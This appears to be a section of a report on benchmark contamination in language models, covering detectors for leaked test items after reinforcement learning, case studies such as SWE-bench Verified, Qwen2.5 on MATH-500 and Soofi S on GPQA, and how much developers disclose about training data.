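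*From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares fine-tuning with RL on the benchmark MATH-500. The researchers placed 64 of its problems among 640 RL prompts for the model Qwen2-7B and held out another 64. Fine-tuning left a far stronger trace than RL. They attribute this to RL's reward, which does not depend on the reference text. RL changed the probability of that text, but not in a way that distinguished the problems the model had trained on from the held-out ones.

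RL leaves a different kind of trace, because reinforcing successful attempts at a prompt makes the model's later attempts more alike. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the DAPO prompts and grouped its attempts at each problem by the reasoning steps they shared. The attempts fell into no more than two groups for 45% of the training problems and 22% of unseen problems. The narrowing affects all problems to some degree, so it doesn't clearly separate training problems from unseen ones.

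### Detectors designed for reinforcement learning

*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, by Tao, Wang and colleagues, introduced Self-Critique, a detector meant to measure this narrowing. It uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and about 0.69 when two tokens split it evenly.

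The tester gives the model a problem, has it pick the most likely token at every step, and records the entropy at each token. The tester then shows the model its own response, asks for a different line of reasoning, and records the entropy again. The score is the cosine similarity of the two entropy sequences multiplied by the length of the shorter response divided by that of the longer. The cosine similarity is 1 if the sequences have the same shape. Two responses of 1,000 and 800 tokens with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.72. A high score means that the model kept to its first line of reasoning even when asked for another, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that it trained on the problem. When they asked only for an unusual approach, without showing the model its first response, the results fell nearly to the level of guessing.

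To test the method, they built RL-MIA, a set of RL training runs with known leaks. They mixed 15 of the 30 problems from each of the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams into a corpus of 46,000 mathematics prompts, with each leaked problem appearing twice. They also used two kinds of computer-generated logic puzzle, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, and leaked 50 of each kind into training sets of 1,000 and 500 prompts. They then tested whether the detector could distinguish the leaked items from clean ones.

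Self-Critique reached an average AUC of 0.70 on a Qwen model and 0.64 on a DeepSeek model. The best earlier method, which measures how the probability of a text changes when unrelated text precedes it, reached 0.59 and 0.54. The paper's headline gain of "up to 30%" is the relative increase from 0.57 to 0.74 on a third model.

These figures rest on few items. With 15 leaked and 15 clean AIME problems, an AUC of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.90. Exposure during pretraining also makes post-training leaks harder to detect. On GSM8K, whose problems appear in many models' pretraining data, Self-Critique scored 0.59 overall but 0.88 on the tenth of the items with the weakest signs of pretraining exposure. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and Tao and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

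Later tests have not reproduced the result. Zhang, Yue and colleagues followed the RL-MIA recipe for the logic puzzles, using the same two base models. Self-Critique averaged about 0.50 in their tests, compared with the average of about 0.66 that its inventors had reported. It averaged 0.504 in the large-scale tests by Zhang, Liu and Wei.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues propose a simpler measure of the narrowing, called Min-kNN Distance, which doesn't require probabilities. The tester samples 32 responses to a problem and measures the distance between every pair, which is the number of single edits needed to turn one response into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The tester then finds each response's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the ten smallest of these distances to get the score. A low score suggests that the model trained on the problem. The method averaged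 an AUC of 0.70 over eight models and performed almost as well when the researchers reworded the training prompts, so it might also catch soft contamination.

Four of those eight models were published models, whose seen problems came from their own training sets and whose unseen problems came from AIME and other benchmarks. Responses to hard contest problems may vary more regardless of training. This cannot fully explain the method's results, because it also averaged 0.68 on the four models with matched puzzles. But those models had trained on small sets of similar puzzles. At the scale of Zhang, Liu and Wei's tests, the average fell to 0.509, although it was 0.571 for mathematics prompts after RL, the best result of any method there.

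Access to the weights may help. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) blanks out key information in a problem and measures how far the model's internal states shift, compared with the shift for similar problems. It then rewords the blanked problem and measures how much those states vary. Problems the model had seen in training tended to show larger shifts and less variation, and a score combining the two measures reached an AUC of 0.80 on one model. With the threshold set to flag 5% of unseen problems, the score caught 46% of the seen ones. The 30 seen problems came from the model's training set and the 30 unseen ones from AIME 2026, so a difference between the sources could again explain part of the result.

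### How later training hides an earlier leak

Developers usually run RL after fine-tuning, so a leak in the fine-tuning data usually has to stay detectable after another stage of training. Wang and colleagues tested whether it does. In their first scenario, a general model learned to reason by fine-tuning on data that included half the questions from six benchmarks, then went through RL on other problems. In their second, four models that could already reason were fine-tuned on the test questions as the last step. The table shows the average AUC of six detectors for the Qwen model in the first scenario and for all four models in the second.

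| Detector | Leak in fine-tuning, before RL | Same model after RL on other problems | Leak in the last step of a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability relative to a reference model | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average probability | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Least probable tokens (Min-K%) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Most probable tokens | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Similarity of repeated responses | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
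| Completing the question | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

When Wang and colleagues extended their short RL runs to 156 steps, the detectors that work without a reference model did little better than guessing. The leak's effect on scores faded much less than the evidence of it. After RL, the contaminated Qwen model averaged 45.6% on the six benchmarks, against 40.5% for a model that went through the same stages without the test questions. Further fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the leak in this way, so extra training alone does not explain why detection got worse.

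Wang and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, the limit that many RL algorithms place on how far one round of training can move a token's probability. Right answers to unseen questions start out less probable and more varied than those to seen ones. In their analysis, clipping removes the influence of the most unusual successes, and typical answers then gain more probability on unseen questions than on seen ones, until the two groups look alike. Their proof relies on simplifications, including RL on the benchmark's own questions. An experiment gives more direct support, since RL lowered the AUC of the average-probability detector by 14 points with clipping and by only 2 without it. Because clipping is a standard part of these algorithms, ordinary training could remove the evidence of an accidental leak.

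They explain the second scenario differently. Fine-tuning on half of a benchmark made the models more confident on both halves, by about the same amount. A model that already reasons well seems to learn the kind of problem rather than the wording of one solution, so no gap appears between seen and unseen questions. The detectors also had to work from responses the model wrote during the test, because an outsider does not have the reasoning text used in training.

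### What a positive or a negative result supports

A company that offers a model only through an online interface decides what users can see besides the text. Tao and colleagues note that many interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each step. Self-Critique lost little accuracy when limited to the top three, but the item-order test won't work under this limit because it needs the probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies. If the company also shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, testers using Self-Critique or Min-kNN Distance have little left to compare.

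| Method | Access it needs | What else could produce a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the test text | Probability of every token supplied | Predictable text, or comparison items from another source |
| Item order | Probability of every token supplied | A natural order in the file |
| Recitation | Text responses | A passage that is easy to complete |
| Canary string | Text responses | A page that quotes the string without the test |
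| Fresh or altered items | Text responses and new items | Harder new items |
| Self-Critique | Full responses with the likeliest tokens' probabilities | A problem with only one natural solution |
| Min-kNN Distance | Many full responses | A problem with only one natural solution |
| Internal states (LaRA) | The model's weights | Comparison items from another source |

A positive result is convincing when other explanations are implausible. Exact recitation of a long and unusual item, or a tiny p-value for a randomly ordered file, shows that the model was trained on the test at some point. Neither shows that the developer included the test deliberately, or how much it raised the score. Of the results here, only a large drop in score on new items of equal difficulty bears directly on how much the score was inflated.

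The statistical detectors provide much weaker evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a model trained on a certain item, and uses a detector with a threshold that flags 5% of unseen items. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, a positive result raises that chance to about 48% if the detector has an AUC of 0.7, but only to about 24% if it has an AUC of 0.53, which is what the best method achieved in the large-scale tests.

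A negative result is even weaker evidence. In the same example, it lowers the chance of overlap from 20% to about 18% with the better detector and hardly changes it with the weaker one. A clean item-order test does make it unlikely that the model's pretraining data included many exact copies of the file, and equal scores on old and well-matched fresh items make heavy reliance on memorized answers unlikely. But a model could produce both results after RL on reworded test items or on thousands of problems from the same template.

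## What has been found in models already released?

Most of what outsiders know about overlap in released models comes from a few cases, and the statistical detectors described above contributed little to them. In one case, a developer asked its rivals' models about a benchmark. In another, readers of a published dataset came across test questions in it. Two of the cases, FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena, involve a developer's access to a test rather than any known overlap.

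### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its problems from resolved GitHub issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the repair, and writes a change to the code. Hidden tests then check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. The reference solution, called the gold patch, is the repair that the project's own programmers made. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

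OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. It took the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

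Latent Space's interview with two OpenAI researchers, *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, breaks down the faulty problems by type. In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed from the gold patch in some detail. One such test imports a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In 26 problems, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the issue never mentioned. One of these problems came from a code change that fixed three issues, but the model sees the description of only one. The other seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

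The 59.4% applies only to the problems o3 found hard. The audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The 82 it found flawed are 16.4% of the 500, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. An Anthropic model has since scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least about 50 of the 82. Some of those passes could be good guesses, since "get_annotation" is a fairly natural name for that function. Others probably required knowledge of the actual repair.

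Faulty tests and contamination are separate problems, since a brand-new task can have weak tests and a model may have seen the solution to a well-tested task in training (*Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 2026). In this audit, however, the faulty tests helped reveal the contamination, because a model can pass a test for an unstated detail only by guessing or knowing that detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. If exposure explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score through these tasks alone. It may also have helped on ordinary tasks, where its effect would go unnoticed.

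OpenAI then looked for similar knowledge in three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to get each model to reveal details of the task. GPT-5 could change its approach after every reply. One judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. Another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in the strongest cases, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

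All three models reproduced material from some tasks. GPT-5.2 was given part of one sentence from a Django issue and wrote the exact condition that the gold patch adds. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's ID and produced details of the issue, the corrected code and the line numbers of the change. These are convincing examples of recitation, but the Claude example is weaker. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were already in Astropy's public code, which the benchmark supplies to the model. The question also described what the repair was meant to stop. The example shows that Claude could reproduce some of Astropy's code from memory, but it doesn't show that Claude could reproduce the solution.

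OpenAI published examples but no rates, so nobody outside the company can tell whether each model could recite five tasks or two hundred. The examples also do not show at which stage of training a model learned the material. The corrected Django code has been part of Django since the repair, so a model could have learned it from any later copy of the framework in its pretraining data. It could also have learned it in supervised fine-tuning, if the developer turned GitHub repairs into prompts and responses. The gold patch would then be the response, which fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce, so the earlier argument that recitation points to pretraining is weaker here. A developer may also have used the same repositories to build RL environments, but RL reinforces the model's own solutions and would not teach it to recite the gold patch.

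Filtering out the benchmark's own files would not have prevented this exposure. Mia Glaese, one of the OpenAI researchers in the Latent Space interview, said that the company normally adds canary strings to the evaluations it publishes, but code taken from public projects has none.

According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues (2024) found that 32.67% of successful SWE-bench patches involved a solution already present in the issue text or comments. A model can exploit this leak in the test prompt without any exposure in training. When Liang and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the files involved in a problem, the models succeeded up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for material outside the benchmark. The gap suggests that the models knew the SWE-bench projects unusually well, but the 53% shows that they can often succeed without that familiarity.

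OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. When OpenAI questioned models about its tasks, it found fewer and milder signs of exposure, and no model produced a complete gold patch. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted a day after OpenAI's announcement, describes an audit of 100 random tasks, many of which had tests that barely checked the requested feature. OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks itself and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports that an automated review found 200 broken tasks and human reviewers found 249. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

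Some memorization is also suspected on the newer benchmark. Anthropic's screens flagged some problems in the company's SWE-bench tests for signs of memorization, according to a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 announcement quoted in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*. Anthropic added that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held without those problems, but the headline SWE-Bench Pro score of 64.3% included them. Comparing two models from the same company is also a limited check, because both may have seen the same material.

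### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from the test portion of MATH, which has been public since 2021. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, the 2025 study mentioned earlier, gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and had it write the rest. The model reproduced the missing text exactly for about 55% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for about 4%. The Qwen model did so for none of the problems from a benchmark released after it. It could hardly have guessed the exact wording and numbers of half of MATH-500, though a model can sometimes guess how a mathematics problem ends.

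Tu and colleagues ran a similar test with the first 80% of each problem. They compared how often the models reached the correct final answer on MATH-500 and on AIME 2025, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models. As a control, they had the models complete questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct answer, MATH-500 | Correct answer, AIME 2025 | Exact completion, SimpleQA |
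|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.0% | 3.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 58.2% | 0.0% | 19.4% |
| Llama | 2.8% | 0.0% | 19.9% |

The SimpleQA results make it unlikely that the Qwen models are just better at completing any text. But the correct-answer figures are harder to interpret than the exact completions in the earlier study, because AIME problems are much more difficult than most MATH problems. A strong model that guessed the missing fifth of an easy question and then solved it would also do well on MATH-500 and badly on AIME. Tu and colleagues describe the method as one signal among several, which can miss reworded items and does not measure how much of a benchmark was in the training data.

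The evidence suggests that the MATH problems entered during the training of the base models, before outside researchers did any RL. They may have come from ordinary web text, or from the questions with worked solutions that developers now add to the later parts of pretraining, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3. Alibaba has not published the data that would show the source.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) drew more attention to the issue with a separate set of experiments. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RL but assigned rewards at random, so wrong answers were as likely to be rewarded as right ones. The model's MATH-500 score still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when the rewards were correct. Models from other families, including Llama, gained little or nothing from random rewards. Lambert thinks only contamination in the base model can explain this result.

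That conclusion is too strong, because other explanations are possible. Random rewards contain no information about the right answers, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues propose that it comes from the model's habit of reasoning in code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a short program in its solution, without running it, and its answers are more often correct when it writes one. During training with random rewards, the share of such solutions rose from about 65% to over 90%.

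The researchers also explain how random rewards could strengthen a habit. On average, random rewards should raise each token's probability as often as they lower it, so the changes should cancel out. But clipping, which limits these changes, favours tokens the model already prefers. When the researchers removed clipping, the reliable gain disappeared.

Part of the improvement may also have come from better presentation of answers. A base model often loses marks because it rambles or puts its answer in a form the grader does not recognise, and RL can correct this without improving the mathematics. An unfairly low starting score would make any later gain look bigger.

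To separate memory from ability, *Reasoning or Memorization?* used arithmetic problems generated by a program, which no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards improved the Qwen model and random rewards did not. This result supports the contamination explanation, but long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways, and a preference for reasoning in code may not help equally with both. The explanations are also compatible, since clipping could explain why random rewards strengthen whatever the model already favours, and memorized solutions could be part of what Qwen favours on MATH-500. The exact completions are good evidence that Qwen2.5 saw many of the problems, but it is still unknown how many of the 21 points came from that exposure.

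### GPQA questions in the data for Soofi S

In July 2026 a German consortium of research institutes and companies released Soofi S, an open model for German and English with about 32 billion parameters. The consortium also published much of the model's training data. The machine-learning researcher Elie Bakouch and others found that this data contained lightly reworded questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test included in the model's results table.

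Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirmed the finding in a revised version of their report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. The questions were in a dataset called QA-base, which was supposed to contain paraphrases of the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training portion. Its creators published all the test questions as a single file, and Hugging Face labels such a file "train" by default. The consortium's software selected files by their labels, so it took the test questions, paraphrased them and added them in English and machine-translated German.

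QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for the annealing phase, the last major part of pretraining, when a model trains on higher-quality text with progressively smaller updates. The leak therefore occurred in a base model, before any post-training. But developers also use question-and-answer data like QA-base in fine-tuning, and the same mistake in file selection could occur at any stage.

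The model's GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during annealing. Droste and colleagues tracked this score throughout and saw no sign of the leak, because it climbed gradually and other scores rose too. Over the same period, the score on the programming test HumanEval rose by 18.3 points, and the score on the science and mathematics part of MMLU rose by 9.0.

Some of the 11.1 points may have been real improvement. A comparison with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture but different training data, gives a rough idea of how much came from the leak. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that Soofi S originally beat Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. On three other tests of science or academic knowledge, the MMLU science subjects, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, the two models were within about a point of each other.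 The leak therefore plausibly produced most of the GPQA lead, but this is far from proof. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a gap of 9.6 points is about two standard errors, and Soofi S also led by 15 points on a mathematics test for which the consortium reported no leak. Measuring the leak's effect directly would require repeating the annealing phase without the GPQA questions.

The consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison. It also checked the rest of QA-base and found the same error with three other benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. It had not reported scores on any of these, but disclosed the problem so that nobody would take a high score from someone else's test at face value. According to The Decoder, the consortium says that the ranking of the models did not change and that the company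 Ellamind confirmed the results in an evaluation on unpublished questions. Ellamind is a member of the consortium, so its evaluation was not independent.

For future models, the consortium will remove the cause of the error by accepting only benchmark files that the benchmark's original publication identifies as training data. It will also search its final training data for word sequences that match its tests, but that search alone might have missed the GPQA questions, which had been paraphrased and translated.

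Outsiders could find these questions because they could read the data. If the consortium had published only the weights, outsiders would have had a model with a good GPQA score, a smooth training record and a leak of reworded items, the kind detectors are worst at catching. Nicolas Flores-Herr of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, one of the project's participants, made much the same argument in defence of open development. He has an obvious interest in making it, but the facts support him. The earlier discovery of ZebraLogic test items in Olmo 3's RL data also depended on published data.

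### FrontierMath and o3

FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The research organisation Epoch AI commissioned them from mathematicians, paying roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25% of them, when the best earlier result was 2%. On the same day Epoch AI revised its paper about the benchmark to disclose that OpenAI had funded the project and had access to most of the hardest problems and their solutions. Epoch AI had not mentioned this in the first version, six weeks earlier, and some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work or who would receive it.

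Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI responded publicly the following month. Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu acknowledged that Epoch AI should have been more open with its contributors and had failed to negotiate for the right to tell them. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was withholding a separate set of problems from the company to check results independently.

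No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this agreement. The company had a reason to keep it, because it needed a hard test of its own progress, and training on the problems would have spoiled that test. But the agreement did not rule out other uses. A developer can use the problems and solutions to compare versions of a model, decide how long the model should reason, or check whether a grader recognises sound mathematical arguments. All of these would count as tuning toward the benchmark.

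Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%. This does not show that access to the problems inflated the first score, because the public model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably allowed more computation per problem, and the set of problems had changed between the two tests. A better check would compare one model's score on problems that OpenAI had with its score on equally difficult problems that OpenAI did not have. Even that would reveal only a large effect, because a score of 25% on 50 withheld problems has a standard error of about 6 points.

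### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of questions. Visitors type in a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. A model can therefore do well without training on test items, but its developer can still gain an advantage by choosing which version to enter.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The site let selected developers test unreleased models and did not publish results for the ones they abandoned. Singh and colleagues argue that this systematically favors companies that can enter many variants.

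Part of that advantage is luck. If 27 variants are equally good, the highest measured rating will on average be about two standard errors above their true rating. With a standard error of 5 rating points, that is a gain of 10 points, which corresponds to winning 51.4% of votes instead of 50% against an equal opponent. If the site then measures the chosen variant again with new votes, this part of the advantage disappears.

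The other part of the gain from choosing among variants remains, because the variants do differ. A developer who picks the one voters like best gets a model suited to those voters, who may be responding partly to length, friendliness or formatting. When Meta announced Llama 4, it quoted a high Arena rating for an experimental version that it had optimised for conversation. The version that people could download ranked far lower when the site later tested it.

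The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed several of the paper's figures and its conclusion. They replied that all developers were welcome to submit more models, and that a company was not treated unfairly just because a competitor chose to run more tests. They also saw no sense in publishing ratings for models that the public could not use. The reply is reasonable on fairness between companies, but a reader who sees one rating still cannot tell whether it belongs to a developer's only entry or to the best of 27.

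### Proof, exposure and suspicion

These cases differ mainly in how directly anyone has examined the training data. In the table, "proven training" means that someone found test items, or reworded versions of them, in the training data. "Proven exposure" means that a model's output shows that the text was included in its training, but nobody has located the source. For comparison, the table also includes the Olmo 3 case from the section on score gains.

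| Case | Strength of the evidence | Training stage | Known effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S, GPQA | Proven training on reworded items | End of pretraining | Up 11.1 points during the phase, from all causes |
| Olmo 3, ZebraLogic | Proven training on exact copies | RL | Up 4.5 points during the stage, from all causes |
| Qwen2.5, MATH-500 | Proven exposure | Base-model training | Not measured |
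| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, SWE-bench Verified | Proven exposure for some tasks | Unknown | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | Strong suspicion; the published example shows only knowledge of the older code | Unknown | Not measured |
| o3, FrontierMath | Suspicion; proven access to the problems | None shown | Not measured |
| Llama 4, Chatbot Arena | Selection among variants, with no claim of overlap | After training | Not measured |

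Both cases of proven training on benchmark data involve developers who published their training data. They are little evidence of which developers have the most overlap with benchmarks, because nobody can search the data behind GPT-5.2 or Qwen2.5 in the same way. Counting confirmed leaks would therefore make developers who publish their data look more careless than those who don't.

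## What do developers disclose today, and why do they withhold the rest?

When a model's training data is private, outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to report. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues surveyed 30 developers. They took each developer's latest flagship model with published benchmark results, read the papers, reports and web pages containing those results, and searched for terms such as "contamination" and "overlap". Nine of the 30 developers had either released the training data or reported its overlap with the benchmarks they used, in specific terms and with a clear account of their method.

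| How the developer passed | Models |
|---|---|
| Released the training data | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), RedPajama-INCITE (Together AI), StarCoder 2 (BigCode) |
| Published an overlap analysis | GPT-4 (OpenAI), Llama 3.1 (Meta), Qwen2 (Alibaba) |
| Published an analysis and the code for it | Palmyra X V3 (Writer) |
| Described how it removed test items before training | Apple Intelligence (Apple) |

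Of the 21 developers that failed, 20 had published no analysis, among them Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. The other, Google, had published an analysis for Gemini 1.5 Pro but described too little of its method. Zhang and colleagues gave every failing developer a chance to reply, and three of the nine passes came from this outreach. They also tried to get developers to measure overlap in the same way, with shared benchmarks, tools and scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but most others did not, and the researchers attributed this to a lack of incentives.

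A model could pass even if its developer had not checked its post-training data for test questions. The researchers did not judge how good each method was, and their score does not distinguish between stages of training. Pythia passed although it is a family of base models with no post-training to disclose. GPT-4 passed because OpenAI had searched the pretraining data for strings of characters from the tests. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report that the post-training data was far smaller and therefore unlikely to contain any particular question, but that the company had not explicitly checked.

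That argument would hold if test items entered the data at random, as they might in a web crawl. But developers choose post-training prompts for their resemblance to the problems they want a model to solve, which are often the problems in the tests. Olmo 3's post-training data is tiny compared with its pretraining data, yet it contained about half of the ZebraLogic benchmark.

### What developers published in 2026

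Developers now describe a new model mainly in a system card, a report on its abilities, tests and risks. These cards can run to hundreds of pages, mostly about safety.

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a large jump in scores on many benchmarks. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, an outside summary of the card, Anthropic searched its training corpus for test items and removed them. For images, it used perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that hardly change when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. The company accepts that some leakage is inevitable because benchmarks draw on public code, papers and exams. Its response to the remaining leakage depends on whether anyone can build new variants of equal difficulty. For SWE-bench, it has a Claude model compare each patch with the gold patch and rate from 0 to 1 how likely it is that the tested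 model had memorized the solution.

Unlike a search of the pretraining text, this check can catch a solution that the model learned at any stage of training. It has two obvious weaknesses. If a bug has only one sensible repair, a model that works it out from scratch will produce something very close to the gold patch. And a model that remembers which function to change, but writes the change in its own way, may get a low rating. The rating also does not show how many test items were in the training data. The summary's phrase "corpus-level decontamination" does not specify whether Anthropic searched its RL prompts as well as its text.

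Anthropic does not seem to have disclosed much more about training for its later models. *Behold Mythos!*, a review of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed. When Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) focused on what was new in its system card and covered training under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary".

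The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is three paragraphs long. In it, OpenAI says it used diverse datasets, filtered them, partly to reduce personal information, and used RL to train the model to reason. The section does not describe the RL prompts or give any figures for overlap with benchmarks.

OpenAI is more specific about some of its safety tests. It trains its models to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) that other models write. To test whether that resistance carries over to new attacks, it took half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data. Six days after publishing the card, it added an explanation of how its alignment tests relate to training, including which ones it had built after training. OpenAI could disclose this information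 about train-test overlap without publishing any training prompts. This was easier than it would be for a public benchmark, because OpenAI created both the training attacks and the test attacks. Public benchmark items can arrive in data that the company bought or collected, so it would have to search for them.

Google describes its post-training data by category. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement-learning data and human-preference data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the open-weight Gemma 4 models and follows an official European template, also describes post-training data by category, in one sentence. The AI Accountability Lab, which grades such summaries, gave this one a C, mainly because Google answered in general terms where the template calls for detail. Google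 released its flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about one page on model training, in a chapter on safety and security measures.

A claim about Gemma 4 shows how easy it is to overlook post-training. Kili Technology, a company that sells training data, points out that Google's technical report on the models mentions removing benchmark items but not how Google did it. Kili reasons that contamination cannot explain the gain on AIME 2026, because the pretraining data ends in January 2025. But Google may have collected its post-training prompts after that cutoff. The exam took place in February 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the Gemma 4 card to 2 April. There is no sign that Google trained on the exam, but ruling it out would require a statement about the later stages of training.

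The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score AI companies on 100 questions, suggests that disclosure has got worse overall. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, and training data was among the subjects companies revealed least about. The researchers changed some questions between editions, so part of the fall may be due to a harder test. One question asks for the five largest sources of data from a company's own products that it used to build the model. Such data can include test items that outsiders submitted when they evaluated a model. Google replied with a general description of its pretraining dataset and scored zero on the question, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

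The Allen Institute for AI and NVIDIA show that developers can disclose more. The Allen Institute has released the complete data for Olmo 3. NVIDIA had published no overlap analysis when Zhang and colleagues surveyed it, but it has since released large post-training datasets for models in its Nemotron family. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, from August 2026, NVIDIA also lists seven kinds of RL environment, including mathematics, code and multi-step tool use, and names the training method and the software. That list is more detailed than Google's three categories, but the datasets are more useful because people can search them for test items.

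Neither organisation depends on selling access to a leading model. The Allen Institute is a non-profit, and NVIDIA sells the chips that other companies use to train models, so it gains when more people can build them. Their openness therefore doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic would lose as little by publishing the same data.

### Which benchmarks guided development

Even a complete search of the training data for test items would not show whether a lab had tuned its model to a benchmark, and no lab says which public benchmarks it held out. According to Lambert, labs track about 50 benchmarks but publish results for only some of them.

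A developer can make a model look better just by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its rival on all 50 benchmarks, and chance gives each measured difference a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the developer publishes the ten most favourable comparisons, its model will look about 2 points better on average. In practice, developers have less choice, because readers would notice if a famous benchmark disappeared from the table.

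The launch of Gemini 4 led to an argument, which nobody outside Google can settle, about whether the model works as well as it scores. Bao (鲍), in *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平* (2026), summarises a Bloomberg report in which two people familiar with the model said it seemed to suffer from "benchmaxxing", or building a model to score well rather than to work well. Some Google employees found it weaker in real coding work than its scores suggested, especially in designing web pages. Another employee denied that it struggled with real code and said there was broad agreement inside the company that the model was at the frontier. Google called the criticism inaccurate, and Schoon (2026) reported in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* that the company stood by the model.

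These are anonymous impressions, and a model can disappoint at web design for reasons unrelated to tuning. But Google answered with a statement of confidence from the head of Google DeepMind, which readers could not check. A list of the benchmarks the team had not looked at during development would have been better evidence. If Gemini 4 did as well on those as on the others, the accusation would be much weaker.

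Labs have a partial defence in that they do not rely on public benchmarks for their own decisions. Lambert reports that they invest in less noisy internal tests, which let them detect small differences between training runs, and also have people compare models directly. Google DeepMind (2026) says that it uses a broad range of evaluations throughout development and does not rely on internal testing alone. In the same announcement, it concedes that results from a contaminated benchmark can be trusted only to an extent.

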